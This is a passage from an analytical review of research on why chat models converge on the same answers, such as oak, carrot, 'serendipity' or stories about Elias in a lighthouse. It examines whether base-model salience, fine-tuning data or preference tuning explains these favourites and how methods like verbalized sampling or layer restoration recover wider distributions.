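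| Answer | Base, opening A | Base, opening B | Base, opening C | Base, average | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | 50% | 20% | 10% | 27% | 60% |
| Maple | 30% | 60% | 30% | 40% | 25% |
| Pine | 20% | 20% | 60% | 33% | 15% |

A researcher who tried only opening A would see sharpening, because the base model already ranked oak first and tuning widened its lead. Averaged over the openings, oak rose from last place to first, which is a reordering. Both calculations are correct. They differ because oak was among the base model's answers after every opening but was prominent only after opening A.

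With the right prompt, a researcher could make a base model likely to name nearly any tree. After a page about the dry forests of Madagascar, for example, it might well name baobab first. Finding a prompt that makes the base model give the chat model's favourite answer therefore shows only that the base model could produce it. To show that the base model already favoured that answer, the researcher needs prompts that resemble the original question and were chosen without looking at the results.

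### The seed distribution

Samanta and colleagues make the most detailed case that fine-tuning selects something the base model could already do. Their 15 tasks all ask for a random number, such as a die roll, a digit, a prime below 50 or an integer between 101 and 200. They tested Olmo 2 7B and Tülu 3 8B at every training stage with each of 100 openings, which ranged from "According to my calculations, the number is" to "Aye aye captain! Thar number be:". When asked for a random digit, a base model strongly favoured 7 after one opening and 1 after another. After supervised fine-tuning, the answers were nearly the same whatever the opening.

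They compare this to crystallisation, in which a liquid takes on the structure of a single seed crystal. To find the seed, they calculate the mean squared error between every base distribution and every fine-tuned one. This is the squared difference between the two probabilities of each answer, averaged over the answers. The seed is the base distribution with the lowest average error. In the invented example, the error is 0.005 for opening A, 0.095 for B and 0.152 for C, so the distribution after A is the seed.

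They then divide the largest error between the seed and any fine-tuned distribution by the largest error between the seed and any base distribution. For the trees, this is 0.005 / 0.107, or about 0.05. A low ratio means all the fine-tuned answers are close to the seed, while the base model's answers are far from it after at least one other opening. The ratio dropped sharply at supervised fine-tuning in both model families.

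The ratio can also be low for uninteresting reasons. The denominator depends on a single base distribution, so one opening that nearly always produces the same number is enough to make it large. With 100 candidates, a fairly close match was also likely anyway, as explained earlier. A simple control is to scramble the fine-tuned distribution, giving 7's probability to 2 and so on, and look for the closest base distribution again. If the base model matched the scrambled version equally well, the original match would mean little.

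Using the measure described earlier, Samanta and colleagues also found that post-training moved probability onto the answers that cover 90% of the seed. For some tasks, this result is almost guaranteed. If the seed for a die roll is fairly even, for example, all six faces are needed to reach 90%, so every valid answer counts.

A seed from one model family also fit the other. The researchers searched Olmo 2's base distributions for the one closest to Tülu 3's fine-tuned answers, and Tülu 3's probability collapsed onto that distribution during training. They take this as a sign that the seed depends on the task and on language data in general, because they regard the two post-training pipelines as completely independent. But the Allen Institute for AI produced both pipelines and based Olmo 2's on the Tülu 3 recipe, so similar fine-tuning examples could explain why one seed fits both models.

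The tasks most like "Name a tree" fitted the theory least well. For colour names and one-word metaphors about time, the 100 openings yielded no seed, so the researchers used the average fine-tuned distribution instead. This comparison shows that later stages stayed within the range set by fine-tuning, but it gives no evidence about the base model.

Even where the base model already had the favoured pattern, or seed, it was one pattern among a hundred until fine-tuning made it the response to every opening. Samanta and colleagues list predicting the seed before fine-tuning as an open problem, so nobody can yet say why one available pattern becomes the favoured one rather than another.

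### Adding one metaphor to the training data

Putting a chosen answer into the training examples tests more directly what fine-tuning can introduce. Fortier and colleagues began with the Llama 3.1 8B model described earlier, lightly fine-tuned on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors on unrelated topics. They then repeated the training with one extra metaphor for each of their five topics, using the same request in training and testing.

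In three separate runs, the extra metaphor used the vehicle that the first model had named most often, second most often or sixth most often. In a fourth run, it used a food that the first model had never named, such as a sandwich for time or a potluck for language. The most often named vehicle reached a share of 48% to 92%, depending on the topic. The sixth reached 1% to 12%, and the foods never became common for any topic.

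Those runs trained a small set of added weights. Training all of the model's weights gave similar results, with these shares for the favourite vehicle:

| Topic and favourite vehicle | No extra metaphor | One extra metaphor with the favourite | One extra metaphor with a food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time: river | 57% | 90% | 39% |
| Nostalgia: photograph | 79% | 75% | 32% |
| Doubt: shadow | 20% | 39% | 16% |
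| Language: map | 31% | 59% | 18% |
| Hope: seed | 30% | 60% | 26% |

The foods never appeared in the samples, but the food metaphors still seem to have changed the answers. The favourite's share fell in every topic, and for nostalgia it fell by 47 points. With 100 samples per topic, the 4-point drops could easily be chance, but the 47-point drop is unlikely to be. Perhaps the odd example made other unusual comparisons more likely.

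Fortier and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that fine-tuning data can amplify convergence but not introduce it. In their own follow-up, the model learned to use the sandwich metaphor when it appeared five to seven times in the training data, though they tested repetition only with metaphors for time. They consider even one copy a strong intervention, because models converge on many answers that have no example in the post-training data. Training also used that copy about 14 times, once in each pass through the data.

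The river and the sandwich may differ only in how far each had to climb. Raising an answer's raw score by a fixed amount multiplies its odds by a fixed factor. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each copy of an example multiplies the odds by five:

| Share before | After one copy | After five copies | After seven copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 2% | 9% | 98% | almost 100% |
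| 0.001% | 0.005% | 3% | 44% |

With one copy, the favourite becomes dominant, an uncommon answer becomes somewhat more common, and a very rare one still doesn't appear in 100 samples. A few more copies make the rare answer common too. This roughly matches the experiment without assuming that the model can't learn new answers. Real training is less regular because it pushes an answer's probability up less as that probability approaches 1.

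This result is hard to apply to a commercial model, because the size of the training set hardly changed, so the experiment cannot show whether the number of copies or their share of the data matters more. Six copies in about 1,000 examples is the same share as some 13,000 in 2.15 million, which is far more than most answers would get, but six is very few if the number of copies matters more.

The experiment also measured how common each vehicle was among the answers of a model that had already been fine-tuned. An answer that was rare there may not have been rare in the base model, so the results show how a second set of training examples interacts with the first.

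### How base models rank the popular answers

Parikh's comparison of probabilities measures salience more directly, because it used the same kind of prompt for every category and did not search for openings that worked. The base models gave the most popular chat answer the highest probability on a short list of candidates in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance.

In Olmo 3.1 32B, the popular answer came first in 68% of categories both before and after supervised fine-tuning, although its average share of the probability given to the listed answers grew. This is good evidence that fine-tuning mostly strengthened answers that already came first.

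The total stayed at 68%, but individual categories could still have changed. For example, fine-tuning could have moved the popular answer into first place in ten categories and out of first place in ten others. Checking this requires comparing the top answer in each category before and after fine-tuning.

The popular answer is also the favourite of 105 models taken together, and the model under test doesn't always share it. After fine-tuning, Olmo 3.1 32B still preferred a different answer in about a third of the categories. To find out where those preferences came from, a researcher would have to check the base model for Olmo's own favourites, which may not be on the short list.

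Part of the 68% could also come from the instruction data that Olmo's base model saw in midtraining.

### Favourites that changed after pretraining

In the number-picking task described earlier, Lovering and colleagues compared the most likely number in eight base models with that in their chat versions. The two numbers matched in 48% of cases on average, with individual pairs ranging from 35% to 58%.

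The paper describes the top answer as "often preserved", which is fair if a 48% match rate is well above chance. Its results put chance at 5%, but this seems too low. An even distribution would have given each valid number 23% on average, so two favourites picked at random would have matched about 23% of the time. The observed rate is about twice that, though the favourite still changed in roughly half of the cases.

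Many of these changes may have been small. The base models gave their top number only 28% on average, barely above the 23% an even distribution would give, so the second choice was probably close behind. If the top number had 28% and the next had 24%, preference tuning with β at 0.1 would make them equal if raters chose the second over the first 50.4% of the time. Because the chat models gave their top number 66% on average, a tiny change in order could look like a strong new preference. The chat models' prompts also asked them to match their probabilities to the numbers in the text, while the base models' prompts did not. This difference could have changed some favourites even without any change in the weights.

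"Name a tree" is probably a different case. If the base model already names oak twice as often as any other tree, a small difference in reward will not displace it. The size of the base model's lead is therefore a good indicator of how easily tuning could have changed the favourite.

Parikh found another sign of change in two DeepSeek chat models, V3-0324 and V3.2, which descend from the same base model. Their most common answers differed in 40 of the 96 categories. Nobody tested the base model itself, but it has only one favourite answer to a given prompt, so at least one of the chat models must have moved away from that favourite in each of the 40 categories.

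The number 40 is too high because some of the disagreements are sampling noise. V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 categories, but V3.2 did so in only 7, and its answers included Esperanto and Swahili for a language and the Charleston for a dance. Eight runs often misidentify the favourite of a model whose answers vary widely. At a temperature of 0, the difference in surprisal between the two models shrank from 1.62 bits to 0.55, so most of it came from how widely V3.2 sampled. Comparing the two models' favourites at that temperature would have been a cleaner test.

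The two models also differ in more than their post-training. DeepSeek made V3-0324 by redoing the post-training of its V3 base, with reasoning from R1, another of its models, in the training data. V3.2 went through continued training as well as a new reinforcement learning recipe. Parikh attributes the gap to "training after the base", which is accurate but covers more than what most people call post-training.

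### The source of "serendipity"

The best candidate for an answer added by fine-tuning is still "serendipity" in Olmo 3.1 32B. The base model gave it in 0 of 199 attempts, and the supervised fine-tuned model gave it in 27 of 198. The base model's true rate could have been as high as 1.5%, so fine-tuning probably made the word at least nine times as common. But 199 attempts are too few to tell whether fine-tuning added the word or promoted one the base model would already give on rare occasions.

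Parikh also searched the fine-tuning data for the word and found it in 395 of 2.15 million examples, or about one in 5,400. Some of those examples teach the model to use software tools, and one of the invented tools returns a random word, most often "serendipity" (21 times). A model trained on these examples might well learn that "serendipity" is a typical random word.

A language model wrote the tool's output, so the preference may have come from that model, with the fine-tuning data only passing it on. Finding where it started would then mean looking at that model's own pretraining and post-training. The same could be true of any favourite in a chat model that learned from synthetic examples.

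Parikh says the evidence is a correlation. Olmo 3 7B, which had closely related fine-tuning data, produced the word in none of 50 attempts at any stage, so the examples alone may not be enough. (A model that produces a word 5% of the time would still miss it in all 50 attempts about 8% of the time.) The finished larger model produces "serendipity" in only 2% of its answers, hardly more often than the base model might have, and far below the 46% across all 105 models in the census. Parikh proposes training the base model twice, with and without the examples that contain the word. If "serendipity" became common only with those examples, they would be the cause.

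### Elias and the lighthouse

Hamilton and Mimno (2026) carried out a similar search on stories written by chat models. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, they had four models write 20,000 stories in response to requests such as "Write a story". The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model that reasons before answering. Over half of the stories contained a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had a character named Elias.

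Hamilton and Mimno used another model to extract the characters' names, places and professions, then picked out the 11 words that were most common across the stories. At least one of them appeared in 88.3% of the stories. Since Olmo 3's training data is public, they could count the same words there. They also counted them in 2,700 contemporary novels. These are the rates per million words for four of the 11:

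| Word | Generated stories | Novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Fiction in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| Lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |

The names Elias and Elara seem to come from post-training. Elias was 13 times as common in post-training fiction as in pretraining fiction, and Elara was 90 times as common. The evidence that the lighthouse comes from post-training is much weaker, and "keeper" was rarer in the post-training stories. Different parts of the same stock story could therefore have different origins.

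Of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data, 3,053 contained at least one of the 11 words. Some are ordinary words, such as "baker" and "mayor", so this is not a count of stories about Elias or lighthouses. Hamilton and Mimno found documents that contain the words, but they did not remove those documents and retrain the model, and they never sampled stories from Olmo's base model. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) therefore overstates the result when it calls their study an end-to-end attribution of the pattern to its source documents. The training data of the other three models is not public.

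The paper concludes that the number of such stories in the training data cannot explain why they dominate, since they make up under 4% of the post-training stories. It suggests that training may have steered models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the other stories, but leaves this question for later work.

The 4% may be the wrong figure to compare with, though. Many people who ask for a story specify the characters, as in fan fiction, and a model learns little from those stories about what to write when the request leaves everything open. Suppose that only 2,000 of the 78,958 stories answered an open request, and that half of those had a lighthouse. Lighthouse stories would be 1.3% of the total, but a model that learned what to write for each kind of request would put a lighthouse in half of its stories for open requests. Hamilton and Mimno found that their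 lighthouse stories were concentrated among generic fiction, which fits this explanation. Counting the words separately for open requests would test it.

The share of stories with one of the 11 words rose from 3.0% in the supervised fine-tuning data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. This could mean that preference tuning taught the pattern, but the DPO count covers only the preferred responses. If Elias appeared equally often in the rejected responses, DPO would probably have done little to make the name more likely.

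### Word frequency

Pretraining may supply most of the favourites, but models don't seem to simply name the words they have read most often. Parikh checked this against a word-frequency list compiled from many kinds of text. Among the answers the models gave, the favourite was the most frequent word in only 14 of the 96 categories, and "serendipity" ranked 113th out of 122.

For example, when asked for a vegetable, the models answered "carrot" 92% of the time and "potato" in only 4 of 828 answers, although "potato" is about three times as common in text as "carrot".

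Parikh also calculated that if a model drew each answer in proportion to its frequency in text, the favourites would have an average share of 12%. Their actual average was 63%. This gap alone does not rule out frequency as the source, because tuning could have sharpened a distribution that started out proportional to frequency. But sharpening keeps the answers in order, so the most frequent word would still have come first. The 14 out of 96 result is therefore stronger evidence against frequency.

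Within a category, words that were more common in text tended to be given as answers more often. The rank correlation averaged 0.30 and was positive in 82 of 95 categories. But how common a favourite was in text had almost no relation to how dominant it was (a correlation of 0.08). Parikh concludes that frequency helps determine which answers are available and that something else selects among them.

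The frequency list counts every use of a word, whatever its meaning. Parikh argues that this favours the frequency explanation, but it could also make that explanation look wrong. "Sole" and "perch" would rank as very common fish because of their other meanings, so if a model named the fish people write about most, its answers would seem not to follow frequency. A fair test would count only the uses that refer to the category.

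Names in model-written fiction show a similar mismatch. Mozo Quesada and colleagues collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models and compared the characters' names with official name records. In English, Spanish and German, the five most common names in the stories included none of the five most common in the records. In French, Leo topped both lists, but it accounted for 16.6% of the characters and only 0.7% of births. Novelists do not choose names as parents do, so the records are a rough comparison. But Elias and Elara were rare in contemporary novels too, as the lighthouse study shows.

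Pretraining could still be the source, because a base model also learns which words follow which contexts. "Potato" may be common because people write about cooking and farming, while "carrot" may come up more often where a text needs an example of a vegetable. In a preliminary analysis, Fortier and colleagues likewise found that frequency in the pretraining corpus alone could not predict which metaphors models converge on.

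For an open model such as Olmo 3, researchers could count how often each vegetable follows phrases like "vegetables such as" or "name a vegetable" in the pretraining data. If "carrot" were the most common, the pretraining data would explain why the model favours it. If "potato" were, the preference for "carrot" would have to come from somewhere else, and researchers could test each checkpoint to find when it appeared.

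## Recovering a wider distribution without a base model

Most leading chat models have no public base model, so only the companies that made them can run the comparison described so far. Some other ways of prompting a chat model still produce a far wider range of answers than "Name a tree" does, but it is harder to tell whether this wider distribution resembles that of the unreleased base model.

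### Verbalized sampling

In verbalized sampling, the user asks the model for several answers at once, with a probability for each, instead of asking for one answer many times. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the typicality-bias explanation, introduced this method and published a prompt for it. The prompt tells the model to generate five responses to each query, each with a text and a numeric probability, and to sample them at random from either the full distribution or its tails, where every response has a probability below 0.10.

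They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to whatever prompt it receives. It answers "Name a tree" with a single tree, and "Name five trees" with a list that gives no reason to weight one tree more than another. When asked for five trees with probabilities, it writes probabilities that could match the base model's. Their proof shows only that a match is possible, because it sets the written probabilities equal to the base model's and then confirms that drawing from them reproduces the base model. An experiment is needed to show whether a real model writes those probabilities.

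Their main experiment used the question "Name a US state". They asked two chat models for all possible responses with probabilities, and averaged the results over ten trials. To approximate the pretraining data, they counted state names in RedPajama, a public collection of about 900 million web documents. These are the KL divergences from the corpus counts, where zero would be a perfect match:

| Model | Direct question, 500 answers | Plain list of states | Stated probabilities |
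|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16.16 | 0.438 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.89 | 0.438 | 0.132 |

The direct question mostly produced a few states, such as California and Texas. Its scores look worse than they should. KL divergence can be infinite when a model never gives an answer that the corpus contains, so scores this high presumably depend on the tiny number used in place of a zero probability.

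The plain list is a fairer comparison. It gives every state equal weight, so 0.438 is the distance between the corpus and a uniform distribution. The stated probabilities were about 70% closer to the corpus in both models, so they contained information about how often each state appears in text.

These numbers were not necessarily the base model's, though. RedPajama is only a stand-in for either model's training data, and counting state names in it doesn't show how a base model answers the question. States are also an easy case. California and Texas have the largest populations, so a model that wrote down rough population shares might have scored well too. Zhang and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

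Most of the extra variety comes from asking for a list. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked eight models 40 questions, each with at least 20 valid answers, and collected 100 answers per question. Asking directly produced 10% of the valid answers on average, asking for a plain list 64%, and verbalized sampling 67%. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise reports that verbalized sampling did about as well as or worse than a plain request for all the answers. With 100 answers from GPT-4o to simple questions, the plain request reached 93% coverage, and also asking for probabilities lowered coverage to 87%. Someone who wants more trees can therefore ask for a list, and needs the probabilities only to know how much weight each tree should have.

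Zhang and colleagues compared one chat model with its base model, using poems. On a measure of variety in meaning, the base model behind Tülu 3 70B scored 45.4%. Direct requests scored 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference tuning, while verbalized sampling stayed at around 30%, or two-thirds of the base model's score. The tuned model could therefore still produce much of the lost variety. But two equally varied sets of poems can have nothing in common, so these scores don't show whether the tuned model's poems resemble the base model's.

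### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee asked GPT-4o to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It chose A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, its single answer changed to B, so the model was using the instruction. When asked to describe the distribution in one call, it gave 70% and 30%.

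They tried ten prompts on five such distributions. Eight of the prompts asked for one draw per call, and none of them had an average total variation distance from the target below 0.43. The two that asked for a description averaged 0.03. One of the eight gave the model a sampling algorithm to follow step by step, but the algorithm needed a random number, which GPT-4o is poor at producing. When Jang and colleagues asked it for a random integer from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls.

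The 70/30 contrast is less impressive than it looks, because the prompt already contained both percentages and a correct description required little more than repeating them.

Their survey experiment is more informative because the model had to supply the numbers itself. They used 100 opinion questions from Pew surveys, each with a five-point scale. In one method, GPT-4o answered every question as 100 simulated people of different ages, incomes and so on. The pooled answers were 0.46 away from the real distribution. A single request to describe the public's answers, with no simulated people, reduced the distance to 0.22.

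Poorly chosen simulated people do not explain the difference, since the distance was still 0.48 when Jang and colleagues copied the demographics of actual respondents. The larger problem was that the simulated people repeated themselves. In 57% of cases, the same simulated person gave the same answer all 50 times a question was asked. Even on the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst, its description was closer to the real answers than the simulated people were (a distance of 0.34 against 0.49).

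Other researchers have found the same gap. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports that most general-purpose models come closer to human data when they describe a distribution than when researchers sample from them repeatedly. In *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), Llama 3.1 70B was good at identifying which biased coin had produced a set of flips but poor at producing such flips.

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, tested a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, it gave heads a probability of 67.8%. The best training-free method they tried removed only 19% of the model's error. They then trained the model by rewarding outcomes it produced too rarely and penalizing those it produced too often, which lowered the probability of heads to 4.1%. This training requires access to the weights and a known target distribution, and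 "Name a tree" has no such target unless we already know what the base model would say.

### What a description measures

The distribution a model describes may only reflect what it has learned from text about frequencies, such as how many people hold an opinion or roughly how often writers mention Texas. That knowledge is useful for predicting a survey, but salience concerns which answer comes up first. Jang and colleagues showed that the distributions GPT-4o described resembled the American public's answers, but this isn't evidence that they resembled the answers of GPT-4o's base model.

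Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, asked three chat models to predict how people in particular countries would answer the World Values Survey, and collected both a written distribution and the next-token probabilities. The two had different top answers on 37% of questions. The written distributions were closer to the human ones overall, mainly because their spread was more realistic. Their top answers were about as accurate as those from the token probabilities. The average entropy was 0.77 for the human answers, 0.83 to 0.87 for the written distributions and 0.17 to 0.51 for the token probabilities.

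A distribution that a model writes out can match people's answers well because it is flat. When Liu and colleagues named no country in the prompt, Mongolia was the second-closest match to Olmo 3.1 32B's descriptions among 66 countries and regions, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers happened to be spread almost evenly.

One proposed method mixes the two distributions until the top answer is nearly always the one the model would give. On average, this raised agreement about the top answer from 72% to 96% and increased the distance from human answers only from 0.29 to 0.34. The method makes sense for simulating a survey, but it would not help to trace a favourite, because it is designed to keep the chat model's favourite on top.

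*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) tests something closer to free recall by asking for travel destinations. Asking repeatedly for one destination gave a very different distribution from asking once for destinations with probabilities. The two differed by 0.61 to 0.64 on a scale with a maximum of 1. The paper concludes that the first method captures the model's single pick and the second captures its beliefs about probabilities. That may be right, but the same difference would appear if tuning had narrowed the single picks while the stated probabilities preserved the base model's distribution.

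The wording of the request adds to the uncertainty, because Zhang and colleagues asked for each state's probability "relative to the full distribution" without saying which distribution they meant. A model could reasonably take this to mean how often people name a state, how often the state appears in text, or how likely the model itself is to name it.

An open model with a published base could settle the matter. A researcher would ask the chat model for a description, then compare it with the base model's first answers and with word counts from the pretraining corpus. The comparison is only informative for categories where those two disagree. Vegetables are a promising choice, since chat models favour "carrot" over the more common word "potato". With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

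| Answer | Base model's first answers | Corpus counts | Chat model's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot | 50% | 15% | 25% |
| Broccoli | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Tomato | 20% | 30% | 25% |
| Potato | 10% | 45% | 35% |
| Total variation distance from the description | 0.30 | 0.15 | – |

Here the description is twice as close to the corpus as to the base model, so it would be a poor substitute for the base model's recall distribution. The states experiment could not have shown this because it had only corpus counts.

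Olmo's description could closely match its base model without introspection, since any well-informed model might describe vegetables in much the same way. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) counts a model's answers about itself as introspection only if they predict its own probabilities better than a nearly identical model's answers do. By that standard, Olmo's description would have to predict Olmo's base model better than a similar model's description does.

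Words that became favourites during tuning would make the clearest test cases. One is "serendipity", which made up 14% of Olmo 3.1 32B's answers after supervised fine-tuning. A description from the fine-tuned model that gave the word about that share would reflect the model's current answers, while one that matched the base model would give it almost no share.

### Temperature, bans and unusual answers

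Raising the temperature is the simplest way to widen a chat model's answers, but it often achieves little. In Jang and colleagues' tests, the gap between GPT-4o's top two options ranged from 3.75 to more than 16 nats. A 70/30 split corresponds to a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 nats. Temperature divides the gap, so a 14-nat gap would need a temperature of about 17 to produce that split, and OpenAI allows at most 2. At that limit, the top option would get 87% even with the smallest gap.

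A temperature of 17 would not help anyway, because a model samples from its whole vocabulary. Suppose 100,000 irrelevant tokens each have a log-probability 30 nats below that of the most likely token. At a temperature of 1, their combined probability is about a hundred-millionth of the top token's. At 17, it is about 17,000 times the top token's, so nearly every answer would be nonsense.

Some companies let users see the probabilities of the most likely tokens. If tuning only sharpened the distribution, those tokens are still in the base model's order, and raising each probability to a suitable power below 1 would recover the base distribution. In the invented tree example sharpened by an exponent of 3, that power is one third. But users can't tell from the chat model alone what the exponent was or whether sharpening was the only change. Applying the same calculation to the example with a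 bonus for baobab leaves baobab first at 29%, although the base model named it only 5% of the time.

Banning a model's most common answer mostly reveals its next most common one. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls. A researcher could then ban 37 too, and continue this way to build a ranking. But each ban changes the prompt, and mentioning a number may itself affect the next answer, so the ranking might not match the original order.

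Asking for something unusual can also concentrate the answers on a few favourites. When Parikh asked 44 models to "Name an unusual fruit", 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. The models named 12 different fruits, compared with four for the plain question, but the top three still made up 84% of the answers. Durian seems to be the standard example of an unusual fruit, much as oak is of a tree, so we can infer little from its 44% share about how often any model would name durian when asked simply for a fruit. The version of verbalized sampling that asks for answers from the tails could have the same problem.

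Rewording the question from call to call works better. When Jang and colleagues tried this on five open-ended survey tasks with four small open models, the entropy of the answers rose by an average of 0.98 nats (1.4 bits), although this figure includes differences between the wordings. Changing only details such as spacing and punctuation raised it by 0.01 nats.

### Restoring layers in open models

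Researchers who have the weights of both a chat model and its base model can combine the two. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) replace a single block of consecutive layers in the chat model with the corresponding layers from the base. This method, called selective layer restoration, needs no training, and the hybrid takes no more compute to run than the chat model.

The researchers decided which layers to restore using prompts such as "Generate a random integer in the range [0, 5]". Each prompt has a known set of valid single-token answers, so they could calculate the total probability of the valid answers and the entropy among them directly from the model's probabilities. They tried every possible run of layers and chose the one with the highest entropy that kept the total probability of valid answers to at least 90% of the chat model's. The search took 30 to 60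 minutes on one graphics processor.

The chosen run was 6 layers long in Llama 3.1 8B, 16 in Qwen2.5 7B and 11 in Gemma 2 9B. Restoring more layers generally made the answers more varied but less often valid. For each original chat model, some hybrid had a better balance of variety and validity, matching or beating it on both. The chosen hybrids also gave more varied output in creative writing, open questions and mathematics, while quality stayed high.

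Anyone who can build such a hybrid could also prompt the base model directly. But the hybrid usually follows instructions, so it avoids many of the unusable answers that base models give. It is weaker evidence of which answers the base model favours, because the search chose layers for how evenly the hybrid's answers spread over numbers and letters. A hybrid might name trees more evenly than either parent model, or favour a tree that neither of them does. Researchers would have to check its answers against the base model's before using them as a substitute.

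### Whether suppressed answers survive

All the methods that use only the chat model assume that the suppressed answers can still be recovered. Dierking and colleagues tested this in the models they had trained to favour one side of a cultural divide, such as individualism over collectivism. They checked whether each model could still answer from the other side when told to, and whether it could recognise which of two responses expressed that side.

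Both abilities declined at similar rates as training went on, and they declined faster when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weaker. Dierking and colleagues considered whether models failed because they no longer recognised the requested side or because they recognised it but did not follow the instruction. In most failures, the model had not recognised the requested side.

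For Llama 3.1, both scores ended near zero. Dierking and colleagues then briefly fine-tuned the model on recognition questions about both sides, without instructing it to adopt either. Both scores rose to over 90% on new questions, and the model mostly kept its trained preference when no side was specified. This does not prove that the model had failed to adopt a side when instructed because it failed at recognition. The researchers acknowledge that the two kinds of prompt had similar wording, so practice on one could have directly helped with the other.

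A recognition score near zero is also well below chance. A question counted as recognised only if the model identified the right response for both sides. Random guessing would achieve this about a quarter of the time, so a model that had merely forgotten the difference should have scored around 25%. Scores near zero suggest that the model kept choosing the response it had learned to prefer, whatever the question asked. This looks more like an overlearned habit than lost knowledge, which would explain why a little retraining was enough. Some partly trained models could still argue for the other side in their own words after they had stopped choosing it from two options, though further training weakened that ability too.

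Ordinary chat models have not had such one-sided training, and GPT-4o readily switched from 42 to 37 when told to. Learning to answer "oak" also doesn't teach a model that an elm is not a tree. The results are more worrying for verbalized sampling, because the tuned model also writes the probabilities. If training can change a model's answer to "Which of these responses is collectivist?", it might also change its estimate of how often people name elms. If a chat model's description puts oak first, the base model may have favoured oak too, or tuning may have changed both the answer and the description.
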